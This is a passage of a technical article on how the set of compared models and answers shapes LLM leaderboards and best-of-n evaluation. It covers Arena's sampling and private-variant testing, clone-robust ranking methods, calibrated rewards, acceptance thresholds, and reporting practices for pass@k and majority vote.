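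*Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind LMArena's leaderboard, can reweight the votes. According to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's newest published policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling rates Arena sets. In the example, giving every pair equal weight would remove the effect of how often C appears, but not the effect of including C at all. B would still rank first with C in the pool, and A would rank first without it.

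The pool of models keeps changing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists 13 additions to the text leaderboard in September 2026 alone. In May 2026 Arena also began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats, which brought in longer and harder prompts. A model's score can therefore change even if its developer hasn't changed the model.

### Unequal sampling and retired models

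Singh and colleagues studied about two million Arena battles and 243 public models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They disclose that most of the team works at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports large differences in how often Arena showed each company's models. In early 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, these differences don't bias the scores, but they do make the scores of models shown less often noisier. A model with a tenth of the votes has about three times the error.

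Frequent sampling also gives a company more of the users' prompts, which it can train on. To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on Arena itself. The objection is fair, though the Arena-Hard prompts do come from Arena's users.

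Arena also retires models. Singh and colleagues found that it had "silently deprecated" 205 of 243 models, meaning that it had cut their sampling to almost nothing without telling the provider. Only 47 of the 243 were on the official list of retired models. Since 205 and 47 add up to 252, at least nine models must be in both groups, so not all 205 were deprecated silently. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of models whose weights are public and 89% of fully open-source ones.

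Votes on a retired model still affect other models' scores, even though users' prompts have since changed. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated matches among four models, first mostly on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Removing one model halfway through completely changed the final order of the four. They had chosen models whose strengths depended heavily on the task (one beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size on Arena.

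Retirement can also make the network of battles sparser. If the pool splits into two groups with no battles between them, votes within each group can't show how one group compares with the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, a dense network gave the correct ranking, while a sparse one misplaced four models. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena's network could split in this way but don't show that it has.

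### Removing one model from the data

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested how much real rankings depend on which models are included. They used a public dataset of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models rather than the live site, whose main text leaderboard has more than five million votes. They removed a model or a whole family of models, refitted the scores, and checked whether the remaining models had changed order relative to one another. A model that moved up only because a higher-ranked model had been removed therefore didn't count as a change.

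Including or leaving out one family of models could shift another model's rank by up to four places. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because one of them had taken part in about 14,000 battles, more than any other model. For 42% of the models, including or leaving out a single other model changed their rank by at least one place.

Some of this movement is noise, because removing a model also removes thousands of votes. Fleisig and colleagues therefore deleted the same number of votes at random, in five trials for each removed model. For 38% of models, adding or removing one other model still produced a bigger gain than any random deletion did.

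Five trials are a weak control. Even if removing a model were no different from deleting random votes, it would have a larger effect than any of the five trials up to one time in six, and each model had 54 others whose removal could do this by chance. Ties in rank make such accidents rarer, but the 38% probably includes some. The results are good evidence that a single model can move others by about one place in a dataset of this size. They are weaker evidence about the text leaderboard, which has about 50 times as many votes.

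The same team also tried to raise particular models in the ranking by adding ten copies of whichever other model helped the target most. Each copy had the same results as the original, so this had the same effect as counting the copied model's battles 11 times. In the example with A, B and C, a supporter of B could add copies of C. One model rose from 19th to 4th, though the average gain was 2.7 places. Giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, to 2.8.

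### Publishing the best of many private variants

A company can also test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March. They identified the owners by asking each model who had made it, so some attributions may be wrong. A company didn't have to publish every result, so it could test many variants and release the highest-scoring one.

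A developer that tests several models on Arena and publishes only the highest-scoring one is doing best-of-n selection, with the models as candidates and Arena's voters as the scorer. Because the score is noisy, this may pick the wrong winner, as it may when the candidates are answers. The winner's score is also published, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates it.

Suppose a model's true score is 1200, and luck makes its measured score either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. A single test gives 1200 on average. If the developer tests two identical copies and publishes the higher score, it publishes 1190 only when both copies score 1190, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is then 1205, although the model is no better.

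The gain grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes. The table uses the standard error given earlier and assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Identical variants tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same image-and-text model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

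Variants usually do differ in true score, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose ten variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, and voting noise is equally large. The highest measured score will be about 22 points above the average variant's true score. Half of that gap is luck, and the other half is a real advantage with Arena's voters that will remain as more votes come in. A company that tests ten variants will therefore still tend to outrank an equally good company that submits one.

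The team's own simulations gave larger gains, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

LMArena replied that the 100-point figure was unrelated to its data because it came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. By LMArena's analysis, a company that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The calculation in the table gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate looks about right for variants of equal quality. But if neighbouring models near the top are three points apart, an 11-point gain would temporarily raise a model almost four places.

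How quickly the winner's excess rating disappears depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. With ten identical variants and 1,000 votes each, the winner starts about 17 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes and keeps the old ones, the average excess falls to a third, about 6 points. If it counts only the new votes, the average excess drops to zero immediately.

Arena also pointed out that the two Aya-Vision-8B scores had overlapping confidence intervals. This is correct, and a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual with errors of that size. But it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only its better score takes advantage of this noise.

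Arena defended its private testing as fair. It said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It also argued that early feedback helps companies find their best models, which benefits users too. By May 2025, Arena had evaluated more than 400 public models and run more than 300 pre-release tests.

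Another dispute was over whether the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version and promised to tighten its rules.

In its reply, Arena had offered to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the company had tested more than ten variants at once. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in September applies more broadly, to any model first tested anonymously and then released. The model's score is "preliminary" until there are "enough" new votes, but the policy doesn't give a number or specify whether the private votes then drop out. LMArena also explicitly allows multiple private variants and promises a public list of retired models.

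The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* lets a company have an early score listed before general release if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Under the same version, a public model's chance of being sampled is "typically uniform", with adjustments, whereas in September 2025 it rose with the model's score and uncertainty.

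Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result and suggested limiting each company to three variants at a time. Under the newest policy, Arena still shares private results only with the company, which may withdraw a model before testing ends. Readers who see a high score therefore can't tell whether it came from one attempt or 27.

### Clones on the public leaderboard

Even if Arena ended private testing, a company could openly enter several near-identical models and advertise whichever ranked highest. Arena already commonly lists closely related models separately. In July 2026, it added Claude Opus 5 to several leaderboards twice, at two effort settings. Users may well want to compare the settings, but each entry also gets its own votes, so chance affects each result separately.

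Hays and colleagues analyse this case, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and that all voters share the same underlying preferences. This second assumption rules out the disagreement among raters that caused problems with duplicate answers. Under these assumptions, a clone has two effects.

Entering a clone of a model helps its producer partly through what has been called the lottery-ticket effect. The clone gets a fresh draw of noisy votes, which gives the producer another chance to come first. If ten producers each enter one model of equal quality, each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has five of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

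The second is the new-competitor effect. Every other model now also battles the clone, and the results shift the fitted scores a little. This can help or hurt the producer, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. They conclude that cloning benefits a producer if its model has a real chance of coming first on a leaderboard the producer cares about and the producer isn't already certain to win. With unlimited votes, both effects vanish because each clone gets the same score as the original.

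The estimated gains come from a simulation of new votes that treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the true ones. The simulation gave every pair of models the same number of votes, equal to the leaderboard's average, and recorded the best rank among a model's copies.

A single clone raised some models by about eight places on average on the Expert, Multiturn and Coding leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had many more votes per pair. The models that gained most were in crowded parts of the ranking, where a few points can move a model several places. The best models gained almost nothing, since a model that is usually second can rise by only one place.

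The simulation favours Arena in one way, because real voters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. But it leaves out the confidence intervals, which would give a careful reader reason not to take a small lead seriously.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a ranking method that makes clones nearly useless without having to detect them. It works as follows.

1. Each producer submits its models together with a ranking of them, from best to worst. Clones must have places in this ranking too.
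2. Users vote on pairs of anonymous models, and the platform fits Bradley-Terry scores in the usual way.
3. The platform replaces each model's score with the lowest score among that model and all the models its producer ranked above it.
4. The platform ranks all the models by their corrected scores. If two models from one producer tie, the producer's own order decides.

In symbols, if $\hat{R}_k$ is the fitted score of model $k$, the corrected score of model $j$ is

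$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : \text{the producer ranks } k \text{ at or above } j\}$$

Suppose a producer ranks its models X, Y and Z from strongest to weakest, and their fitted scores are 1210, 1225 and 1190. The corrected scores are 1210, 1210 and 1190. Y loses its 15-point lead over X because the producer ranked it below X.

The example of two identical copies with measured scores of 1190 or 1210 shows why cloning stops paying. The four combinations are equally likely.

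| Copy ranked first | Copy ranked second | Best score, ordinary method | Best score, You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1190 | 1190 | 1190 | 1190 |
| 1190 | 1210 | 1210 | 1190 |
| 1210 | 1190 | 1210 | 1210 |
| 1210 | 1210 | 1210 | 1210 |
| Average | | 1205 | 1200 |

The producer's best corrected score is always the fitted score of the copy it ranked first. It must choose that copy before the votes come in, so it can't gain from a lucky draw on the second copy. The new-competitor effect remains, so the guarantee is only approximate. A producer's reward is the total importance, to that producer, of the leaderboards on which one of its models comes first. Hays and colleagues prove that for any small number $\varepsilon$, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, no producer can raise its expected reward by more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from submitting each distinct model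 once.

This guarantee holds even if producers rank their models dishonestly, but it requires that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that each pair gets the same number of votes, and that the models' differences in quality are limited. It also assumes that producers submit all their models before voting starts. If they could add models later, a producer could enter one clone after another, each time ranking the new one first, and stop when one scored well by chance.

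If the producers' rankings are correct, the correction never increases the largest error in any model's score. If the rankings are wrong, the correction can keep a good model below a worse one no matter how many votes come in.

A producer may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose it has a slightly better closed model and an open-weight model that might win the open-weight leaderboard. If it honestly ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model also lowers the open model's score, so the producer would do better to rank the open model first.

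Hays and colleagues offer two variants that deal with these problems. In one, the platform applies a producer's order only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes can overrule a mistaken ranking. In the other, the platform corrects each leaderboard separately. The closed model then can't affect the open-weight leaderboard, and a producer that submits each model once has no reason to lie. However, two models can then appear in different orders on different leaderboards, which may confuse users.

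In simulations with correct producer rankings, the average gain from cloning was about zero on every leaderboard, though a few models still gained up to two places. The final rankings were also closer to the true ones, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage remained when the producers' rankings had moderate errors and disappeared only when the errors were very large.

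The method still lets a company choose among variants in private, but Hays and colleagues don't object to private testing itself. Private testing can help a company work out its own ranking, and it causes no selection bias if the platform discards the votes from that testing and starts again at release.

### Ratings that exact copies can't change

You-Rank-We-Rank still relies on Bradley-Terry scores, so including C would still put B ahead of A in the earlier example. A rating based on game theory would prevent this. It uses a game in which two players each secretly choose a model, and a player's payoff is the percentage of votes their model wins minus the percentage it loses. The maximal lottery from the section on disagreement among raters is an optimal strategy in this game. Each model's rating can be its average margin against that strategy.

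In the example, A beats both other models, so the optimal strategy is always to choose A.

| Model | Margin against the optimal strategy | Place by game-theoretic rating | Place by Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −10 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −20 | 3 | 3 |

Because maximal lotteries are independent of clones, extra copies of A or C wouldn't change these ratings. B's large wins over C don't affect them either, which loses useful information if users often have to choose between B and C. If three models beat one another in a cycle, they tie with a rating of zero.

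This immunity applies only to copies with identical results. On a real leaderboard, two clones get different votes, and one can appear to beat the other by chance. The rating also depends heavily on a few pairs. If A and B have been compared only 30 times, B will win a majority about 23% of the time even though A is better, and B could then take first place. Bradley-Terry scores are less sensitive to such chance results because they combine results against every opponent.

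Repeated prompts can distort a ranking much as repeated models can. Fleisig and colleagues raise the concern that developers can train models to specialise in whatever skills the prompts overrepresent, citing *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Siqi Liu and colleagues. Singh and colleagues report that removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of about 20% of the single-turn prompts that Cohere received from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025.

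A game-theoretic rating could include an opponent who chooses the prompts, and duplicating a prompt would give that opponent no new option. But the opponent would choose prompts that models handle badly, regardless of how often people ask them. A model that is excellent at everyday questions but poor at a rare kind could then rank below one that is mediocre at everything.

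## Ways to fix and report the comparison set

Some of the repairs described so far address one problem each. Clone-robust training and maximal lotteries deal with duplicate answers, and You-Rank-We-Rank deals with repeated entries on a leaderboard. A developer can also keep the comparison set fixed or add a test that doesn't depend on it. Where neither is practical, an evaluator can at least publish the set.

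### Scoring against stored answers

An answer's base quantile compares it with everything a model might write, which nobody can list. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, estimate it from a stored sample. A reference model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, $z_1$ to $z_K$, and a reward model scores them. The calibrated reward of a new answer $y$ is the share of the stored answers that it outscores, with a tie counted as half a win:

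$$\hat{C}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\mathbf{1}[r(y) > r(z_i)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r(y) = r(z_i)]\right)$$

Suppose 100 stored answers to the egg question include 10 copies of A, 30 of B, 40 of C and 20 of D. B outscores 60 of the stored answers and ties with 30, so its calibrated reward is 0.75. A gets 0.95, C gets 0.40 and D gets 0.10. Adding another candidate to the batch doesn't change these rewards.

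Calibration keeps the order of the raw scores but discards the gaps between them. Two reward models that rank answers identically but space them differently, as models trained on best-of-2 and best-of-8 data can, would therefore give the same calibrated rewards. Calibrated rewards also have the same meaning for every prompt, unlike raw scores. Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that an answer's raw score was a poor guide to its rank on most prompts, and that the size of the mismatch varied between prompts.

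They then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on these rewards, with 100 stored answers per prompt. It performed about as well as a model trained with GRPO, which has to generate a fresh group of answers during training. After a further adjustment that favoured high quantiles, the model's best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on a helpfulness dataset, and up to 8% higher on summaries. A larger PaLM 2 model judged these comparisons, and its judgments matched human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time, so people might not notice the smaller gain.

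Quantiles also remove a technical obstacle. The ideal RLHF solution given earlier, which weights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, also needs a constant, $Z$, to make the probabilities add up to 1. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, and a few very rare answers with high rewards dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would need about $10^{40}$ samples. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives the exact value

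$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

A developer can then train on single answers instead of pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while a standard method that learns from pairs reached 30.2%. Matrenok and colleagues describe their method as learning from absolute rewards, but converting a reward to a quantile makes it relative again. A program that passes only 30% of its tests gets the top quantile if every stored program passed fewer.

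### Why the stored sample ages

With 100 stored answers, there is a 95% chance that every calibrated reward is within 0.136 of its true value. This follows from a bound that Balashankar and colleagues use, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2K)}$, where K is the number of stored answers and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. Keeping the error below 0.01 at the same 95% chance would take about 18,400 stored answers.

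The sample is least useful at the top of the range, because an answer that beats all 100 stored answers gets 1.0 whether its true quantile is 0.995 or 0.9999. The best of n answers from the reference model beats all $K$ stored answers with probability $n/(n+K)$. With $K = 100$, this is 14% for n = 16 and 39% for n = 64. If training improves a model to the level of best-of-64, about two-fifths of its answers will get 1.0, and the sample can't distinguish among them.

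The developer can collect a new sample from a stronger model, but this changes what the calibrated rewards mean. If the new sample has 50 copies of A, 30 of B, 15 of C and 5 of D, B's calibrated reward falls from 0.75 to 0.35 even though the answer is the same. Old samples also can't help with new prompts, so the method suits a fixed set of training or test prompts better than a live service.

Even with a fresh sample, a high quantile doesn't show that an answer is usable, so that needs a separate test.

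### Letting raters reject every answer

Rho and Lee give raters an outside option, which is to reject everything on offer. They extend the logit model by giving rejection a fixed score of zero, so that

$$P(\text{choose } i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

The reward $R_i$ is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often raters choose answer $i$ to how often they reject every answer. If 60% choose A, 20% choose B and 20% reject both, A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, and B's is 0, which is the border of acceptability. This removes the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores.

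The border between acceptable and unacceptable answers can still depend on the comparison set, because the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose raters reject an answer half the time when shown it alone, which gives it a reward of 0. If they see two identical copies, they should still reject both half the time, but the logit model can fit that only by lowering the reward to −ln 2, or about −0.69, which makes the same answer count as unacceptable. Rho and Lee consider IIA a tolerable approximation for their purpose and say that closely related answers would need a richer model.

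Letting raters reject both responses also achieves nothing if the developer discards the pairs they reject. Rho and Lee note that raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark a pair "Neither response is valid", but that the dataset's creators left those pairs out of training.

Raters can mark each answer as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to do this for 107 prompts on topics where people's backgrounds might affect the verdict. Each prompt had three answers and three raters. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers won majority approval, and on one prompt none did. Choosing a single winner per prompt made answer A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36, although B had slightly more approvals in total.

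Chua and colleagues take this as evidence of several valid viewpoints, but lenient raters would produce much the same result. Participants approved 65% of the answers. If each approval were random and independent with that probability, two or more answers would win a majority on about 80% of prompts. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of different viewpoints than the 79% figure.

### Acceptability thresholds in best-of-n

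A threshold that works for one answer can fail when a program picks the best of many. The chance that at least one of $N$ answers passes is $1 - (1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance for one. *RSRCC* (2026), which uses best-of-n to build a dataset about changes in remote-sensing images, presents this formula as a reason to draw more candidates. But the formula applies equally to bad answers that pass by mistake. If the scorer wrongly approves 5% of the answers to a hard prompt, the chance that it wrongly approves at least one of 32 answers is 81%.

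Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as $N$ grows. They collect scores on prompts for which the model rarely writes anything acceptable, and let $F$ be the share of those scores at or below a given value. The threshold $\tau_N$ satisfies

$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0)$$

The threshold rises with $N$ so that, on a hard prompt, the best of $N$ answers is as likely to pass as a single answer is to score above zero. In the film-review experiment, the program drew 16 answers and returned the best if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it drew 16 more and required the best of all 32 to score above 0.748. If that failed too, it could return nothing.

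| Outcome | Ordinary best-of-32 | With rising thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer approved | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Unacceptable answer approved | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable answer rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Unacceptable answer rejected | 177 | 336 |

(The paper's text mentions 1,000 test prompts, but each column adds up to 2,000.)

The thresholds cut wrongful approvals by 70%. They also rejected 474 more acceptable answers, about three for each wrongful approval avoided. That is worthwhile only if showing a bad answer does more than about three times as much harm as withholding a good one, which may be true of medical advice but probably isn't of film reviews. Another version kept the threshold at zero and stopped as soon as an answer passed. It reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but approved 225 unacceptable answers.

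Some acceptance rules are relative even though they sound absolute. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), an answer is always accepted once its reward reaches a benchmark, but the benchmark comes from a setting chosen to compete with best-of-n. An answer to a hard prompt could reach it and still be wrong.

### Checking that a threshold works

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, examined how many labelled examples a developer needs before trusting a threshold. The developer wants to approve solutions automatically and be 90% confident that at most a share α of the approved ones are wrong. A standard statistical test either certifies a threshold or abstains. If it tries 20 thresholds, the smallest number of approved examples that can certify one is

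$$\frac{\ln(20/0.1)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

rounded up. For α = 10% this is 51 examples without a single error, and for α = 5% it is 104. Balaji had between 67 and 158 maths problems to calibrate each of seven small models, so the test often abstained.

Frequent abstention can make the guarantee misleading for a developer who acts only on certified thresholds. In one simulation, the test certified a threshold in 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the permitted error rate, though typically by a small margin. The method still met its guarantee because a run that certifies nothing counts as a success.

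A threshold is reliable only for the kind of prompts, and the value of n, that the developer used to set it. When Balaji applied thresholds to other benchmarks, the error rate among approved solutions exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of 27 where it was easier. Using the same signal to pick the best of 32 solutions pushed the error rate 12% to 52% above the target in three of the four cases with a certified threshold.

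### Are rubric scores too inconsistent?

Evaluators can use a test suite to decide whether a program is acceptable, or a known answer to check a maths solution. For most other requests, they need a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. *JudgmentBench* (2026) gives the usual arguments for and against rubrics: they document the reasons for a score, but they can miss qualities that their writer didn't anticipate, and a rater's overall impression may influence the score on every criterion. The paper traces the case for comparisons to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people distinguish two stimuli more reliably than they assign a value to one.

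Some recent results strongly favour comparisons. The review *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a study in which attorneys judged answers of known quality levels. Their pairwise judgements recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A GPT-5.4 judge also matched the attorneys' order better when it compared answers in pairs.

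Single scores from AI judges can also be inconsistent and often tie. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had identical scores, and answers tied for the top score in 99% of cases, which leaves best-of-n to pick at random among them. Direct comparison by GPT-5 recovered some of the differences that the ties had hidden.

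Other results suggest that the problem lies in how judges use the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparisons lost their advantage after recalibration, and attributed that advantage to where the scores fell on the scale, not to the order of the papers. The legal review also cites work on US exams in which a pairwise judge with a rubric did no better than ordinary rubric grading.

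Comparisons are inconsistent too. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports cycles among pairwise verdicts, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and answers that win a comparison despite scoring lower individually. It recommends using a finer scale and the judge's probabilities for all possible scores, not only its final choice. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scales, repeated scoring and separate criteria all improve best-of-n selection for AI agents.

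The evidence for comparisons mostly concerns ranking answers, and even a perfectly reliable comparison can't show that both answers are unacceptable. It would be sensible to reject unacceptable answers with a rubric or a correctness check, then compare the rest. It would then do little harm if the rubric misordered answers near the top of its scale, though errors near the pass mark would still matter.

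A rubric can have its own hidden comparison set. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that lets people write criteria and test them with an AI judge. Some users fitted their criteria too closely to a single example, while others left key terms for the judge to interpret. Users preferred direct scoring when they wanted control, and pairwise comparison when the task was more subjective.

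### Estimating the result for every n

Since the result of best-of-n changes with n, an evaluator should report it for several values. This doesn't require new batches for each one. Given $m$ scored answers to a prompt, the evaluator can average the highest score over every possible set of $n$ answers. The $i$-th smallest score, $s_{(i)}$, is the highest in a set when the other $n-1$ members come from the $i-1$ answers below it, so the average is

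$$\sum_{i=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, s_{(i)}$$

For scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and $n = 2$, the 5 is highest in four of the ten pairs, the 4 in three, the 3 in two and the 2 in one, so the average highest score is (20 + 12 + 6 + 2)/10 = 4.0. The estimate is unbiased because each set of $n$ answers is a fair sample of $n$ independent draws. If the evaluator put each answer back before drawing the next, the average would be 3.8, which is too low because a pair could then contain the same answer twice.

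An evaluator can use the same weights to see what happens when the scorer is wrong. The evaluator sorts the answers by score, then replaces each score in the sum with the quality found by a separate judge. Suppose the answers scored 1 to 5 have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, so the highest-scored answer is the worst.

| n | Average top score | Average true quality of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
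| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0 |

An evaluator who published only the middle column would report steady improvement. When n is close to m, the estimate depends almost entirely on one or two answers, so m should be several times the largest n reported.

### Best-of-n, pass@k and majority vote

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. It is the same estimator with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $c$ of the $m$ answers are correct, the formula simplifies to

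$$1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Unlike best-of-n, pass@k doesn't require picking out the correct answer among the k. A majority vote returns the most common answer and needs no scorer.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model always solves 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions and never solves 20. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It makes 64 attempts at each question, and its scorer picks a correct attempt on 60% of those 30 questions.

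| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 56% |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 50% |
| Best-of-64 with the scorer | 68% |
| Pass@64 | 80% |

If a company announced "80% with parallel attempts", readers couldn't tell whether its product would return the right answer 80% of the time or only produce it in at least one of 64 attempts. A clear announcement would give both the single-attempt result of 56% and the 68% achieved when a scoring model chose one of 64 attempts without seeing the correct answers. It should also specify whether customers get the 64 attempts and the scorer, because otherwise the 56% applies to them.

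*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows where a scorer improves on a vote. With 32 attempts at Countdown, a number puzzle, its scorer reduced wrong selections from 24.7% to 3.1%. The improvement came from questions where correct attempts were in the minority, on which the scorer chose correctly 92.9% of the time. On GSM8K questions where correct attempts were in the minority, it chose correctly only 38.3% of the time. Where correct attempts were in the majority, voting was nearly perfect and the scorer added nothing. The test left out questions with only correct or only incorrect attempts, so these percentages aren't comparable with ordinary benchmark scores.

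Some systems draw N answers and submit k of them. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that a majority vote can keep failing in this setting no matter how large N is, even with votes weighted by perfectly accurate scores. Best-of-n can also fail when the scorer is imperfect. Their method discards answers that appear rarely among the N and submits the k highest-scoring of the rest. This keeps the worst-case shortfall from growing with N, but the method, like Majority of the Bests, needs answers that repeat.

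### What to report

The list below covers best-of-n results, judge evaluations and leaderboards. The last column shows whether each item is something authors have asked for or built into their tools, or something that only follows from their findings.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | Models, prompts, temperature and any filtering | Inferred from Pukdee and colleagues, who show that the base distribution changes the learned rewards |
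| n | Answers drawn, answers submitted, and results for several n | Inferred from Di and colleagues, who treat the two numbers separately |
| Duplicates | Whether anyone removed or merged them, and how they measured similarity | Inferred from the work on clones |
| Scorer | Name, version, and whether it also judged the final result | Inferred |
| Threshold | How often calibration produced a usable one, and the error rate when it did | Argued for by Balaji |
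| Presentation | Whether the scorer saw answers alone or together, and whether changing the order changed the verdict | Order check built into the tool by Ashktorab and colleagues; the rest inferred |
| Aggregation rule | How verdicts became a ranking, and how ties counted | Inferred |
| Pool | The anchor and its informativeness, or the models on the leaderboard, including private variants | Informativeness requested by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, private results by Singh and colleagues; the rest inferred |
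| Date | When the models wrote the answers, when the scorer judged them, and the age of any stored sample | Inferred |
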